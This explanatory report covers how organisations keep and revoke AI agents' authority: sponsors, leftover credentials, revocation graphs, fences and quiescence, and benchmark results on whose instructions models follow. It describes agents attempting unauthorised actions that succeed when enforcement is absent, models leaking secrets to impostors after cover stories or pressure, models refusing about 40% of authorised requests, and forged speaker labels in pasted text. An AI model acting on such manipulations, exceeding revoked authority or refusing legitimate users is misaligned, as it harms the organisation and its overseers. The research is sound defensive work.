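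However, many of these rules can belong to the role or to company policy instead of being a role holder's personal instructions. "Never restart both servers at once" can be a rule of the on-call role, with the head of engineering responsible for changing it. Bob then has to confirm only what Alice ordered during the current outage. Similarly, the company can put lasting payment rules in its finance policy, which leaves Rosa with a shorter list.

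For the remaining instructions, the safest default is to ask the successor to confirm them and to follow interim rules until the successor answers. Prohibitions stay in force. The agent continues routine work that the company can easily undo until a fixed date, and holds anything that is hard to undo. It could keep drafting Harlow's payments early for, say, thirty days, because somebody still has to approve each one.

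### Sponsors, expiry dates and rotas

Microsoft Entra Agent ID, which manages agents' identities, requires each agent identity to have a sponsor, a person or group responsible for its purpose and continued access. Microsoft distinguishes sponsors from owners, who look after the agent's settings and credentials.

Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about what happens when an agent's sponsor leaves. The administrator guide states that Entra automatically transfers sponsorship to the sponsor's manager. But the page on sponsor workflows lists this transfer as a task that an administrator selects when setting up a workflow for employees who move or leave. The consultancy Simform notes the conflict and adds that the task works only if the departing employee's record names a manager. A third page, *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios*, warns that without these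 workflows the transfer happens silently. A company should set up both the transfer and the notifications, and test them before anyone leaves.

Even when the transfer works, the manager may be the wrong sponsor. Dana's manager is probably the finance chief, who may know little about the agent's daily work, and Rosa does not become a sponsor. A group makes a better sponsor. Entra accepts groups whose membership it updates automatically from attributes such as job title, so Rosa could become a sponsor when the company records her as controller. Such a group may be empty while the post is vacant, so the company should also name a deputy.

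Entra doesn't accept role-assignable groups, the kind that can hold Entra's own administrative roles. In May, Microsoft (2026) planned to support more types of group later in the year, but committed only to considering role-assignable groups.

Changing the sponsor changes who makes decisions about the agent's access, but it does not update the agent's instructions, memory or task list. Sponsors can let that access expire or request an extension, which needs a new approval. They can also disable the agent, but only an owner or administrator can turn it back on, according to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a log of changes to the documentation.

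Microsoft recommends that sponsors confirm every 6 to 12 months that each agent is still needed. In May 2026, Microsoft staff told customers that these reviews were still manual (Microsoft, 2026). The change log has since listed preview policies for periodic reconfirmation and an optional inactivity policy. The inactivity policy notifies owners after 60 days, disables the agent after 90 and deletes it after 455. A quarter lasts 90 to 92 days, so if an agent runs only at the end of each quarter, this policy could disable it just before its next run.

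Companies also put time limits on people's access. Microsoft's Privileged Identity Management lets an employee activate a role for a set number of hours. This would suit Alice's on-call permissions, but she could lose access halfway through repairing an outage. On-call tools such as PagerDuty keep a schedule and send each new alert to whoever is on duty. That gets Monday's alerts to Bob, but it doesn't show him what Alice has already asked the agent to do.

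### Access that outlived its purpose

Agents often keep access that nobody uses. The security company Arrakis studied thousands of agents in its customers' live systems over 12 weeks. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (2026) reports that about 76% of the enabled agents had not run for 60 days, and 44% for 180 days. About a quarter of the dormant agents still had their old credentials and an unprotected web address through which an outsider could start them.

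Some of these agents may run only once a quarter, and the figures don't show how many had belonged to people who had left. Arrakis also has a commercial interest in the problem. But a survey by Delinea, another security company, found a similar problem. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* (2026), 42% of the IT and security leaders surveyed had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access when a session ended.

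Job changes cause similar problems. In ITPro's *AI agents are gaining employee-level access. How partners can stop over-privileged automation*, a manager at the identity company JumpCloud describes agents that inherit their creator's permissions and stay active after that person changes position. The column gives no figures for how often this happens.

A break-in at the web company Vercel shows the risk of leftover access. A Vercel employee had signed up for Context.ai's AI Office Suite with a company account and granted it full permissions. Arcade.dev describes the suite as a deprecated product that let people connect AI agents to other applications. Attackers broke into the system that ran it, and *Security Update*, Context.ai's statement, reports that they appear to have used a stolen token to enter Vercel's Google Workspace. Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, so a check of its official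 suppliers would probably have missed the connection. The access was left over from a product rather than a former employee, but the same thing could happen if Dana had connected an outside tool to the company's files and then left.

Access that ends unnoticed can also do damage. A network administrator quoted in Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* (2026) blamed a major outage on an agent using an expired credential. Nobody knew until systems failed, and poor records made the cause hard to trace. Expiry dates therefore need a warning that reaches the current role holder, because nobody will see one sent to Dana's closed mailbox.

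### Checking authority when the agent acts

A company can keep one record of who holds each role and what the role may do, instead of updating every agent when someone changes jobs. The payment system checks this record each time an agent tries to act.

In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe a design of this kind from their company, ChainIT. In their example, a company lets Jane, its finance director, approve supplier payments of up to $100,000, though payments above $25,000 need a second approver. It also lets her authorise a purchasing agent to pay approved cloud suppliers up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month. The system permanently records Jane's grant, but it checks the current version of the company's authority record before allowing each payment. If the company withdraws the agent's authority on Tuesday, the agent can't make a payment on Wednesday,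 even though it can still prove that Jane once authorised it.

Blackburn and colleagues don't specify what happens to the agent's grant if Jane leaves. The grant names her as the person who made it, so the company could either end it when she leaves or keep it until a new finance director reviews it. The company has to choose one of these policies, and checking the record each time the agent acts makes either one take effect quickly.

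The three policies for inherited instructions can be written as checks on such a record. Let $h(t)$ be the people who hold the role at time $t$, and $W(t)$ the instructions that its powers cover at that time. Person $a$ gives instruction $i$ at $t_0$, and the agent is due to act on it at $t_1$. All three policies should require

$$a \in h(t_0) \;\land\; i \in W(t_0) \;\land\; i \in W(t_1)$$

In words, $a$ held the role when giving the instruction, and the role's powers covered the instruction both then and now. If Eli gives an order that only a controller may give and becomes controller a month later, the order stays invalid.

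If instructions persist until changed, this check is enough, provided nobody has withdrawn $i$. The confirmation policy also requires a current holder to have given or confirmed $i$ during their present term. The lapse policy requires $a$ to have held the role without a break:

$$\forall t \in [t_0, t_1]: \; a \in h(t)$$

The record has to keep its past versions as well as the current one, because checking only that $a$ holds the role at $t_1$ would not work for a rota. If Alice is on call again in three weeks, her old order to undo a software update would become valid again.

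The main weakness of this approach is that every action depends on the record. If the personnel office records Dana's departure a week late, her instructions will still work for that week in every system that relies on the record. Blackburn and colleagues acknowledge that wrong or late data and attacks on the service that issues the credentials remain risks. They report no tests of the design, and many companies would have to build the record first. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler says in *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents* that many organisations list their uses of AI, but far fewer record which agents are running and which credentials those agents use.

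The record may also be unavailable. ChainIT's design lets a system use a stored copy of the record's status if the copy is recent enough:

$$t_{\text{now}} - t_{\text{issued}} \le \min(L_{\text{risk}},\, L_{\text{policy}})$$

Here $L_{\text{risk}}$ is the maximum age for the payment's level of risk, and $L_{\text{policy}}$ is the maximum under the company's own policy. If these are 60 and 15 minutes, the copy can be at most 15 minutes old. High-risk payments, such as those to a new payee, need a live check. If the system can't get a recent enough answer, it holds the payment, sends it for review or refuses it.

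Holding a payment for an hour is usually harmless, but the incident agent may need to check the rota during an outage that has taken the rota offline. A strict rule would then stop the agent from restarting the server that the rota runs on. A stored copy would help, but if it listed only the current holder, it would still show Alice at five past nine on Monday, after Bob had taken over at nine. The company can avoid this by including planned handover times in the copy. The copy would still not show a last-minute swap. The company might accept that risk for restarts but require a live check before the agent deletes any data.

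## How can authority be withdrawn without stopping other people's work?

Suppose finance and procurement share an agent, C, that checks suppliers' details before the company orders from them or pays them. C passes some of the work to another agent, D, which searches public company registers. Finance then decides to do its own checks and asks an administrator to revoke C's access, but procurement still needs both agents.

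"Revoke" could mean several things here. In this graph, each arrow is a grant of permission to read supplier records:

```
Company ---> Finance ---> Dana
   |            |
   |            +-------> C ---> D
   |                      ^
   +---> Procurement -----+
```

| What the administrator does | What disappears from the graph | Who loses the permission |
|---|---|---|
| Removes Dana from finance | Finance → Dana | Dana |
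| Withdraws finance's grant to C | Finance → C | nobody, while procurement's grant lasts |
| Disables C | C and all its links | C and D |

The right response to finance's request is to withdraw finance's grant to C. Disabling C would be right if an attacker had taken over C's account, but it would also stop procurement's work. Removing Dana doesn't affect C because C's grant comes from the finance role, not from her.

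When a company withdraws an AI agent's authority, it should also notify outsiders, as it would when a controller leaves. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) applies the common-law rule on apparent authority to AI agents too.

### Eight kinds of revocation

Database designers faced similar choices long before AI agents, because some databases let users pass their permissions on. In 2001, Hagström, Jajodia and colleagues classified the ways of revoking such permissions. Cramer and Casini, in *Postulates for Revocation Schemes*, explain that the classification rests on three choices:

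- Propagation concerns people further down the chain. A local revocation affects only the person who received the grant, while a global one also affects everyone that person authorised.
- Dominance concerns grants from other people. A weak revocation leaves them alone. A strong one also removes those made by anyone whose own authority depends on the revoker.
- Resilience concerns the future. The revoker can delete a grant, in which case somebody else may grant the same permission tomorrow, or issue a ban that overrules new grants until the revoker lifts it.

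The three choices have two options each, which gives eight kinds of revocation. The right kind depends on the reason for revoking. In Cramer and Casini's example, an employee who moves to another post should lose a permission, but the permissions she granted to others should stay. If a user has abused his rights, it makes sense to delete the permissions he granted too.

Finance needs a weak, global deletion. This leaves procurement's grant in place, removes any permissions D had only through finance, and lets finance authorise C again later. If C had leaked supplier records, the company would probably want a strong, global ban, which would override procurement's grant, stop D and prevent procurement from reinstating C.

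Cramer and Casini argue that some of the eight kinds don't work. A weak ban is contradictory, because a ban overrules other people's grants and a weak revocation leaves them in place. Strong deletion also has a dangerous side effect. Suppose the company lets a security agent revoke other agents' access, and a false alarm leads it to delete procurement's grant to C. The company then takes away the security agent's power to revoke, but C stays locked out because the deletion left no trace to reverse. Cramer and Casini would have the security agent deactivate the grant instead, so that C regains access when the security agent loses that power.

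### Working out who loses authority

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, give an exact rule for weak, global revocation. VERA, short for Verifiable Edge Revocation for Agents, is software that connects to existing agent systems. Let $G$ be the graph of grants and $\text{reach}(G)$ everyone that a chain of valid grants connects to a trusted starting point, in this case the company. If somebody cuts link $e$, the parties who lose authority are

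$$T(e, G) = \text{reach}(G) \setminus \text{reach}(G \setminus \{e\})$$

Cutting link $e$ removes authority from every agent who has it now but would not have it without $e$. These agents are connected to the company only through chains that use $e$, so an agent with even one other chain keeps its authority.

Many systems use a cascade instead. It starts at the lower end of the cut link and stops everyone below. The two methods give different answers for the shared agents:

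| Links cut | Who VERA stops | Who a cascade stops |
|---|---|---|
| Finance → C | nobody | C and D |
| Company → Finance | Finance and Dana | Finance, Dana, C and D |
| Finance → C and Procurement → C | C and D | C and D |

A cascade is exact when every agent has only one source of authority. It fails here because C has two.

The bottom row hides a trap for programmers. Suppose the company closes a project and cuts both teams' links to C at once. If the software works out each cut separately on the original graph, it finds that cutting finance's link stops nobody and that cutting procurement's link stops nobody. Combining the two answers leaves C and D running with no authority from anyone. The software has to remove both links before it checks who is still connected:

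$$T(R, G) = \text{reach}(G) \setminus \text{reach}(G \setminus R)$$

where $R$ is the set of links to cut. Liu and colleagues tried 39,991 sets of two to four links on random graphs. Combining separate answers missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases.

A cascade can also stop too few agents. If D belongs to an outside firm, a cascade that follows only the company's own records will stop C and miss D. VERA therefore gives the outside firm signed evidence that it can check for itself. The evidence must include a complete, signed list of the grants that each stopped agent had accepted. Otherwise, somebody could omit procurement's grant and make it look as if C had no authority left.

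### What VERA's tests show

Liu and colleagues tested VERA with LangGraph, a framework for building agent workflows. They ran each of 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times and recorded which agent called which, producing 500 traces. In 13 of the 25 combinations, at least one agent had more than one source of authority.

One test compared VERA's rule with a cascade on 320 withdrawals, selected because a shared agent had another valid grant. The cascade stopped the agent in all 320 cases, while VERA's rule never did. A second test replayed 1,960 withdrawals of single links under several rules. VERA's rule stopped exactly the right agents in all of them, compared with 35.7% for a cascade and 49.0% for a cascade limited to one organisation's records.

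VERA's own formula defined the right answer, so its perfect score is less impressive than it looks. The replay shows that software can reconstruct the grants from a running workflow, apply the formula correctly and reject forged evidence. It also shows that cascades often go wrong in workflows like these. It can't show how often companies withdraw one team's grant to a shared agent, or whether they would want the agent to continue. The 20 repeats test only whether the software is stable, so the variety comes from the 25 combinations, which were run under controlled conditions.

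Shared agents seem to be common. Liu and colleagues extracted 47 workflow graphs from 28 public LangGraph applications, and 31 of them had at least one step with several others leading into it. But these graphs show the order of steps in the code, which may not match who authorised whom.

### Keeping a record of who granted what

VERA's formula needs the whole graph of grants, not just a list of who has access today. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that schedules a data export before the organisation revokes the grant to the agent's manager. The export must not go ahead if the agent's authority came only through the manager, but it may if the organisation had also authorised the agent directly. The access list before the revocation is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to decide whether to allow the export.

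Listing who can pass authority to whom, directly or through others, doesn't solve the problem either. Choi and colleagues prove that for $N$ parties besides the original source, at least

$$2^{N(N-1)/2}$$

different histories can produce the same list and still require different answers later. For ten parties, that is $2^{45}$, or about 35 trillion. Distinguishing among that many histories takes only 45 bits of memory, so an ordinary database can easily keep the necessary record.

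An agent that keeps its own summary of grants and revocations is less reliable than one that receives an exact record. Choi and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 32 pairs of cases that differed in their history of grants and needed opposite answers. With the full history, the model got both answers right in 30 pairs. With a short extract, it got both right in none, because the extracts for the two cases in each pair were identical. In another test, Qwen and Gemma models updated their own memory as grants and revocations arrived. They answered 57 and 61 of 96 pairs correctly, compared with 94 and 88 when they received an exact record.

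The company should therefore keep the record outside the agent and have other systems enforce it. In runs of a Qwen model with enforcement, the check blocked all eight unauthorised actions the agent attempted. In separate runs without enforcement, the agent attempted eight unauthorised actions and all of them went through.

The company also has to decide what happens to a team's grants when the team loses its own authority. Suppose it suspends finance's access for a week during an audit. If the system makes finance's grant to C dormant, the grant takes effect again when finance regains access. If the system deletes the grant, finance has to make it again. A dormant grant is convenient after a short suspension, but after a long one it may restore access that everyone has forgotten.

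### When two teams must agree

The main limit of VERA's formula is that it assumes any one valid grant is enough. Suppose C may change a supplier's bank details only if both finance and procurement authorise it, because a false account number could send payments to a thief. If finance withdraws, C should stop, but under the formula it could continue because procurement's link still connects it to the company.

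Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, handle both arrangements by listing the smallest sets of sources that are enough to authorise the agent. If $F$ is finance and $P$ is procurement, the lists are

$$\text{either is enough: } \{\{F\}, \{P\}\} \qquad \text{both must agree: } \{\{F, P\}\}$$

An agent keeps its permission after a withdrawal if at least one set in the list contains nobody who has withdrawn.

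| Who withdraws | Either team is enough | Both teams must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | C and D continue | C and D stop |
| Procurement | C and D continue | C and D stop |
| Both | C and D stop | C and D stop |

The method also covers rules such as "any two of three". If the legal team, $J$, could also authorise C, the list would be $\{\{F,P\}, \{F,J\}, \{P,J\}\}$. C would then stay authorised after finance withdrew only if procurement and legal had both authorised it.

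Each permission needs its own list of the teams whose authority it depends on. For example, C might be allowed to read supplier records on either team's authority but need both teams' authority to change bank details. If Finance withdrew its authority, C could still read the records but could no longer change bank details.

Even when procurement's authority is enough, C should not automatically finish jobs it started for finance. Zhu and Wang's system records which set of sources each job relied on. If that set includes finance, the job can continue only if a new decision authorises it without finance. That decision must cover the same remaining operation and not allow wider effects. Without this rule, C could use procurement's grant to continue work that only finance had wanted.

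### Why work can outlast its authority

Suppose that on Friday, after Dana approves a payment to Harlow, the accounts-payable agent reserves the money with a payment provider and leaves a message in the provider's queue to release it on Sunday. On Saturday, finance withdraws the agent's authority to make payments. An administrator cancels the task, revokes the agent's token and shuts down its process. Even though all three steps succeed, the provider may still pay Harlow on Sunday.

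Zhu and Wang explain why stopping an agent may not stop the work it started. Cancellation is often only a request, as in MCP and A2A, two protocols that connect agents to tools and to other agents, so an acknowledgement doesn't prove that the work has stopped. Revoking a token makes it useless, but the agent may already have used it to obtain another token or to create a job that never checks it again. Shutting down the process stops a program on one machine, but a message to release money may already be in the provider's queue.

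The notice of a revocation can also get stuck on its way. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide the process into six stages:

1. The issuer records the revocation.
2. The issuer's system queues a notice.
3. The receiving system acknowledges the notice.
4. The receiving system stores it.
5. Every gateway that controls the agent's tools starts to enforce it.
6. No forbidden action takes effect during a set period afterwards.

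A system that reports success at stage 3 or 4 may be wrong. In the main experiment, two receiving systems each passed revocations to four gateways, and the experimenters blocked one receiver's connection to its gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored every revocation, but none reached its gateways, so 112 of 225 calls took effect. This happened in all 30 rounds, and again in 30 rounds on a separate set of machines.

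The figure of 112 is the number of calls the experimenters had assigned to the blocked gateways, not an estimate of how often revocations fail in practice. Liu, Yu and Zhang also tested a live agent that chose its own next steps. When revocation worked normally, the gateways refused all 31 calls the agent made afterwards. With the fault, 344 calls went through, and the agent made 145 changes to files and databases. An administrator should therefore wait for confirmation from every gateway and, for important actions, also check that none happened afterwards.

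### Showing that old authority has run out

Zhu and Wang propose a protocol for establishing that withdrawn authority can no longer cause anything new. They call this state root-scoped quiescence. A root is an original source of authority, such as finance. The protocol deals with one root at a time, so procurement's work can carry on. Suppose the company numbers each version of finance's authority, and the current version is 7:

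1. A central ledger makes the cut by retiring version 7. From then on, nobody can issue, extend or pass on authority under it. The ledger also fixes a list of the systems to check and the messages already sent under version 7.
2. Each system that can take a protected action, such as the payment provider, installs a fence. After this point it refuses every request that relies on version 7. It gives a receipt for each relevant request it accepted before the fence.
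3. Each system finds the tasks, tokens, timers and reservations that still rely on version 7. It closes them, or moves them to another root after a fresh decision.
4. The systems account for every message in transit. Each message has a unique identity, and it must have exactly one outcome: the recipient accepted it, a fence refused it or it expired.
5. A verifier combines the evidence and gives a verdict.

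The fence stops Sunday's payment if the provider installs it before accepting the release. The cut alone would not stop the payment, because the provider already holds the request.

Each message also needs to be accounted for, because the agent's system can correctly report that it has nothing left to send, and the provider that it has nothing left to process, while the release message is still travelling between them. Comparing the total numbers of messages sent and received isn't safe, because one lost message and one duplicate would leave the totals equal.

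The verifier can return three verdicts. "Quiescent" means that version 7 cannot cause any new protected action. "Not quiescent" means that the verifier has detected something still active, such as the release message in the queue. "Indeterminate" means that evidence is missing or contradictory, perhaps because the provider hasn't answered. A timeout never changes either of the last two verdicts to "quiescent". A "quiescent" verdict does not reverse a payment that the provider accepted before its fence.

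Zhu and Wang tested an implementation on 17 cases whose expected outcomes they had registered. All 17 matched:

| Situation | Cases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 | late action went through |
| Cut without a fence | 1 | late action went through |
| Cut and fence | 2 | late action refused |
| Cut and fence, with a restart or an out-of-date process | 2 | late action refused |
| Another root was enough | 1 | work continued under that root |
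| Fence missing or system impossible to inspect | 2 | indeterminate |
| Task still open or message in transit | 2 | not quiescent |
| Actions accepted before the fence | 1 | receipts covered both, quiescent |
| Retries, joint authority and false message records | 4 | invalid requests refused |

The most useful result is the comparison between the cut alone and the cut with a fence. In both arrangements, the worker had scheduled the action before anyone intervened and acknowledged the cancellation before attempting the action, so the fence explains the different results. But the tests used harmless records on a local system, with no real payment provider. They show that the implementation follows its design, but they don't establish that banks and software companies could support it.

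The protocol also depends on strong assumptions. Every route to a protected action must pass through a system on the list, and each of those systems needs a reliable fence. Every job must carry an accurate record of whose authority it used. The ledger must survive crashes, and nobody must be able to forge its records. If an agent has connected to an unlisted outside service, a "quiescent" verdict could be wrong. If a bank offers no fence and no way to inspect pending payments, the verdict stays "indeterminate". The protocol can finish only if every system eventually responds.

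### The simpler remedy

Most companies could start with short-lived credentials. The issuer gives the agent a credential that expires soon. It then renews the credential for as long as the grant lasts. To withdraw authority, the company tells the issuer to stop renewing it.

Let $L$ be the credential's lifetime and $\delta$ the time it takes for the decision to reach the issuer. In the worst case, the issuer renews the credential just before it hears the news, so the agent can use it for up to

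$$L + \delta$$

after the company's decision. If the agent performs $v$ actions per minute and both times are in minutes, it can perform up to $v(L + \delta)$ actions in that period, which is the allowance that Liu and colleagues suggest for authority that is out of date. For an agent that acts twice a minute, with a one-minute delay, the limits are:

| Lifetime | Longest exposure | Most actions after the decision |
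|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 6 minutes | 12 |
| 1 hour | 61 minutes | 122 |
| 24 hours | 24 hours and 1 minute | 2,882 |

An hour may be acceptable for C's searches of supplier records, but it is too long for an agent that can send money, unless the company can also block the agent at the payment system in an emergency.

Very short lifetimes have the same weakness as live checks of the rota, since the incident agent would soon lose its access if the login server failed.

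The limit in the table also holds only if other systems check the credential each time an agent acts. If the payment provider checked it only on Friday, expiry on Saturday would not stop Sunday's payment. Zhu and Wang accept expiry as evidence only when the system has a trustworthy clock and a known limit on delays, and when the evidence covers any work derived from the credential. For example, C might use the last minute of a one-hour credential to obtain a new one-hour credential for D, so the two agents could work for almost two hours in total. The issuer can prevent this by applying attenuation to time, so that no credential outlasts the one it came from.

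Short-lived credentials can also protect procurement's work, provided C has a separate credential for each team. When finance withdraws its authority, the issuer stops renewing the finance credential, and C and D keep working for procurement under the procurement credential. If C used one credential for both teams, the issuer would have to keep renewing it for procurement, and C could keep working for finance.

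## Do language models respect roles when people give them instructions?

Access control limits what the accounts-payable agent can do, but the agent still has to choose whose instructions to follow within those limits. Suppose Dana tells it to hold off drafting payments to Harlow while she resolves a dispute. An hour later, Eli tells it to draft them. Both are allowed to request drafts and the agent is allowed to create them, so Eli's request passes every permission check. Whether the agent still follows Dana's instruction depends on how the language model treats the two messages.

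The review *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* splits the problem into three linked questions: which principal the assistant represents, whether an instruction is valid for that principal, and whether the resulting action is within the authorised scope. A payment system can do much of the checking for the third question but little for the first two, because it usually has no access to the conversation.

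### Several people in one slot

Chat models receive a conversation in a fixed format, with the company's standing instructions in a system slot, the person's messages in a user slot, and the model's replies in an assistant slot. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* points out that this format has no separate slots for different users. An application has to put everyone's messages in the user slot and mark who wrote each one in ordinary text.

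Developers also usually train a model as if it had a single user. They train it on examples that pair one user's request with one good response, then reduce people's preferences between responses to a single score. This training does not explicitly represent two users who want different things.

Text labels also create a security problem. If Eli pastes in an invoice that contains a line formatted like a message from Dana, the model may treat that line as hers. The application should therefore add the labels itself, using names from people's logins, and remove anything in a message that imitates a label.

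### Whom Anthropic wants Claude to heed

Claude's Constitution lists three kinds of principal: Anthropic, operators and users. Operators are the companies and individuals that build products on Claude, and they usually write in the system prompt. Users write in the chat. Whether someone counts as an operator or a user is "determined by their role in the conversation". If a junior developer writes the system prompt and the chief executive types into the chat, the developer is therefore the operator and the chief executive is the user.

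Claude generally trusts Anthropic most, then operators, then users, although this is not a strict hierarchy. It should treat an operator like a "relatively (but not unconditionally) trusted manager or employer", and a user like a relatively trusted adult member of the public. Users also have some entitlements that operators cannot override.

By default, then, Dana and Eli have the same standing, because both are users. As the operator, the company can change this in its system instructions by restricting what users can change or by giving them as much trust as an operator has. For example, it could write that Dana decides on payments and Eli does not. In one of Anthropic's examples, an operator tells Claude to "trust the user's claims about their occupation". That may suit a medical reference tool, but it would be a mistake in a finance agent, because the agent could then treat Marcus as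 the controller just because he claimed to be.

Other parties in a conversation are not principals, so Claude should treat instructions in emails, documents and search results as information. If Eli forwards an email in which Harlow demands payment today, Claude should take account of the demand but let Eli's own request guide what it does. When one Claude agent directs others, it acts as their operator or user and should treat what they send back as information, not orders.

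Anthropic uses these rules in training, but warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match them. Several research groups have tested how models behave.

### Choosing among conflicting instructions

*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* introduced a benchmark called Muses-Bench in April 2026. The revised version covers 26 models and three scenarios: following instructions, controlling access to a secret, and arranging meetings.

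In the instruction scenario, between two and ten simulated employees give the model instructions at the same time. Each has an authority level from 1 to 10. Chief executives have level 9 or 10, vice-presidents 8, managers 6, senior engineers 4, junior engineers 2 and interns 1. In one example, the chief executive orders a halt to new model development and asks for a company-wide announcement, while an engineer wants to continue development and post updates on a personal blog.

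The benchmark decides which instructions are valid by two criteria. They should serve the organisation's stated objective, with company interests and security ahead of personal side requests. When instructions conflict, the one from the person with more authority wins. The model is supposed to accept every valid instruction, including a junior employee's if it conflicts with nothing. If $A$ is the set of instructions the model accepts and $V$ is the valid set, its score is

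$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|A \cap V|}{|A| + |V|}$$

Suppose four instructions are valid, and the model accepts three of them plus one invalid instruction. It scores $2 \times 3 / (4 + 4)$, or 75%. The score drops both when the model obeys someone it shouldn't and when it refuses someone it should obey.

The researchers used 304 cases to test this choice and another 1,298 to test execution, which is whether the response meets checkable requirements such as a word limit. The table shows results for seven of the models, as percentages, including results for the other two scenarios. In those scenarios, "privacy" is the share of unauthorised people who don't get the secret, and "usefulness" is the share of authorised people who do.

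| Model | Choosing instructions | Execution | Privacy | Usefulness | Meetings arranged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.9 | 79.9 | 77.3 | 97.5 | 62.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 82.5 | 100.0 | 61.2 | 59.7 |
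| Llama 3 8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 | 23.0 |

The best models are good at choosing which instructions to follow when someone tells them who outranks whom, but progress has been uneven. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-5.1 scored 94.5%, GPT-5.2 scored 57.1%, GPT-5.4 scored 74.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.9%. GPT-5.2 accepted fewer than half of the instructions it should have accepted, and it identified the complete set of valid instructions in only 11% of cases. A company that upgrades its agent's model should therefore retest this ability. Developers have released stronger models since these tests.

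Nearly every model carries out people's requests less well when those requests conflict. GPT-5.6 Sol satisfied 94.2% of the details when requests were compatible and 86.8% when they conflicted. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate fell from 86% to 62%.

This drop seems to come partly from harder requests, not only from confusion about whom to obey. The researchers tested four models on the conflict cases with only the request of a person with the highest authority. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 66.5%, compared with 73.6% when it saw everyone's messages and 87.3% on single requests from the compatible cases. Removing other people's messages did help two of the models, raising GPT-4o-mini's score by 5.8 percentage points and Qwen3-30B's by 11.0.

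The researchers also tried two remedies on the conflict cases. The first was a written policy, added to the prompt, that listed everyone's identity, role and authority and gave a procedure for resolving conflicts. The second was an external gate that passed on to the model only the requests from the people with the highest authority. The table shows the change in execution, in percentage points.

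| Model | Written policy | External gate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −5.8 | not tested |
| GPT-5.2 | +3.4 | not tested |
| GPT-4o-mini | −4.0 | +15.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | +7.3 | −5.2 |

The written policy clearly helped Qwen3-30B and hurt Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the other two changes could be due to chance. The gate clearly helped GPT-4o-mini, while Qwen3-30B's loss with the gate could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that a gate makes the choice easier but can remove context the model needs for the work. Their gate was also ideal, because it was given the information about who had the most authority.

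The results are mixed and come from four models, none of them among the newest in the benchmark. But they show that a company can't assume adding its chain of command to the prompt will help. It has to test the policy with the model it uses.

### Keeping a secret from some of the people in the room

In the access scenario, the model guards a restricted resource, such as a salary database. The prompt lists the people who may see it, whatever their rank, and tells the model to give them the full content and refuse everyone else. The researchers ran 216 cases with no attack and with three kinds of attack: false claims of authorisation, pressure and role-playing.

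A model can get a perfect privacy score by refusing everyone, so the privacy and usefulness scores need to be read together. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never leaked anything, but it failed to serve about 40% of the authorised people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 served nearly all of them, but in 36% of conversations its final response gave the secret to an unauthorised person. GLM-5.3 did well on both measures, so a model can protect secrets and still be useful.

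Models also tended to get worse at protecting the secret as a conversation went on. Claude Sonnet 5 protected it from 99.7% of unauthorised people in the first round and 91.1% in the tenth. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate fell from 97% to 82% by the fifth round and stayed there, while GPT-5.2's didn't decline. Most models declined fastest in the first six rounds.

In one transcript, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to let an unauthorised person into a data vault. After the person supplied a cover story, the model revealed a secret session ID while repeating that direct access to the vault was forbidden. It had applied the rule to the vault but not to the information inside. If the accounts-payable agent refuses to open a contract for Eli, the company should also check whether the agent will tell him the price.

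Models also behaved differently in groups. When the researchers reran the conversations with only one person speaking, GPT-5.2 served 99.5% of authorised people, compared with 60.3% in a group. But it leaked the secret in 32% of conversations when alone with an attacker, and in none when others were present. Claude Sonnet 4.5 protected the secret better when alone with the attacker. An agent that passes a company's tests in direct messages may therefore fail in a shared channel, and vice versa.

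The meeting scenario was the hardest. The model had to find a time that suited every required attendee, and GLM-5.3, the best model, failed in about a fifth of cases. When the researchers let a single organiser answer for everybody, using the same calendars, success rose by 15 to 32 percentage points in the four models they tested. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to come from keeping track of what each person has said, which an agent also has to do when Dana and Eli give it instructions hours apart.

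### What a ranking leaves out

In the instruction scenario, Muses-Bench measures whether a model can apply a ranking it is given. The prompt identifies each speaker and states their authority level, so the model never has to find out whether Bob is on call yet or whether Dana is speaking as controller. The benchmark simplifies two of the four conditions for a role's instruction by fixing who holds each role in advance and replacing the role's powers with a number. It doesn't test the other two, capacity and the required form.

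The access scenario includes people who lie about their authority, as Marcus did, but the prompt contains a complete and correct list of authorised people, so the model only has to check it. In a real company, Marcus might be missing from the directory because the personnel office is a week behind. The model would then have to look for other evidence or ask someone.

A single number also can't represent authority that covers only one subject. Suppose Grace, the head of sales, is at level 8 and Dana, the controller, is at level 6. If they disagree about a payment to Harlow, the benchmark would normally mark the model correct for obeying Grace, which is the wrong answer in the finance team. The researchers describe the hierarchy as a setting of the benchmark and don't recommend it for real use. They argue that authority should come from an explicit policy that people can inspect, based on things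 such as ownership, delegation and consent.

One of their extra tests comes closer to this. They gave the highest authority to the person with the most junior job title, often an intern, and told the model that authority followed ownership of the task. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-30B did about as well as when titles and authority agreed, so they could put ownership above rank when told to. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell from 70.3% to 63.6%, so it probably relied partly on seniority. The test doesn't show whether any of the models would work out without being told that Dana's word on a payment counts for more than Grace's.

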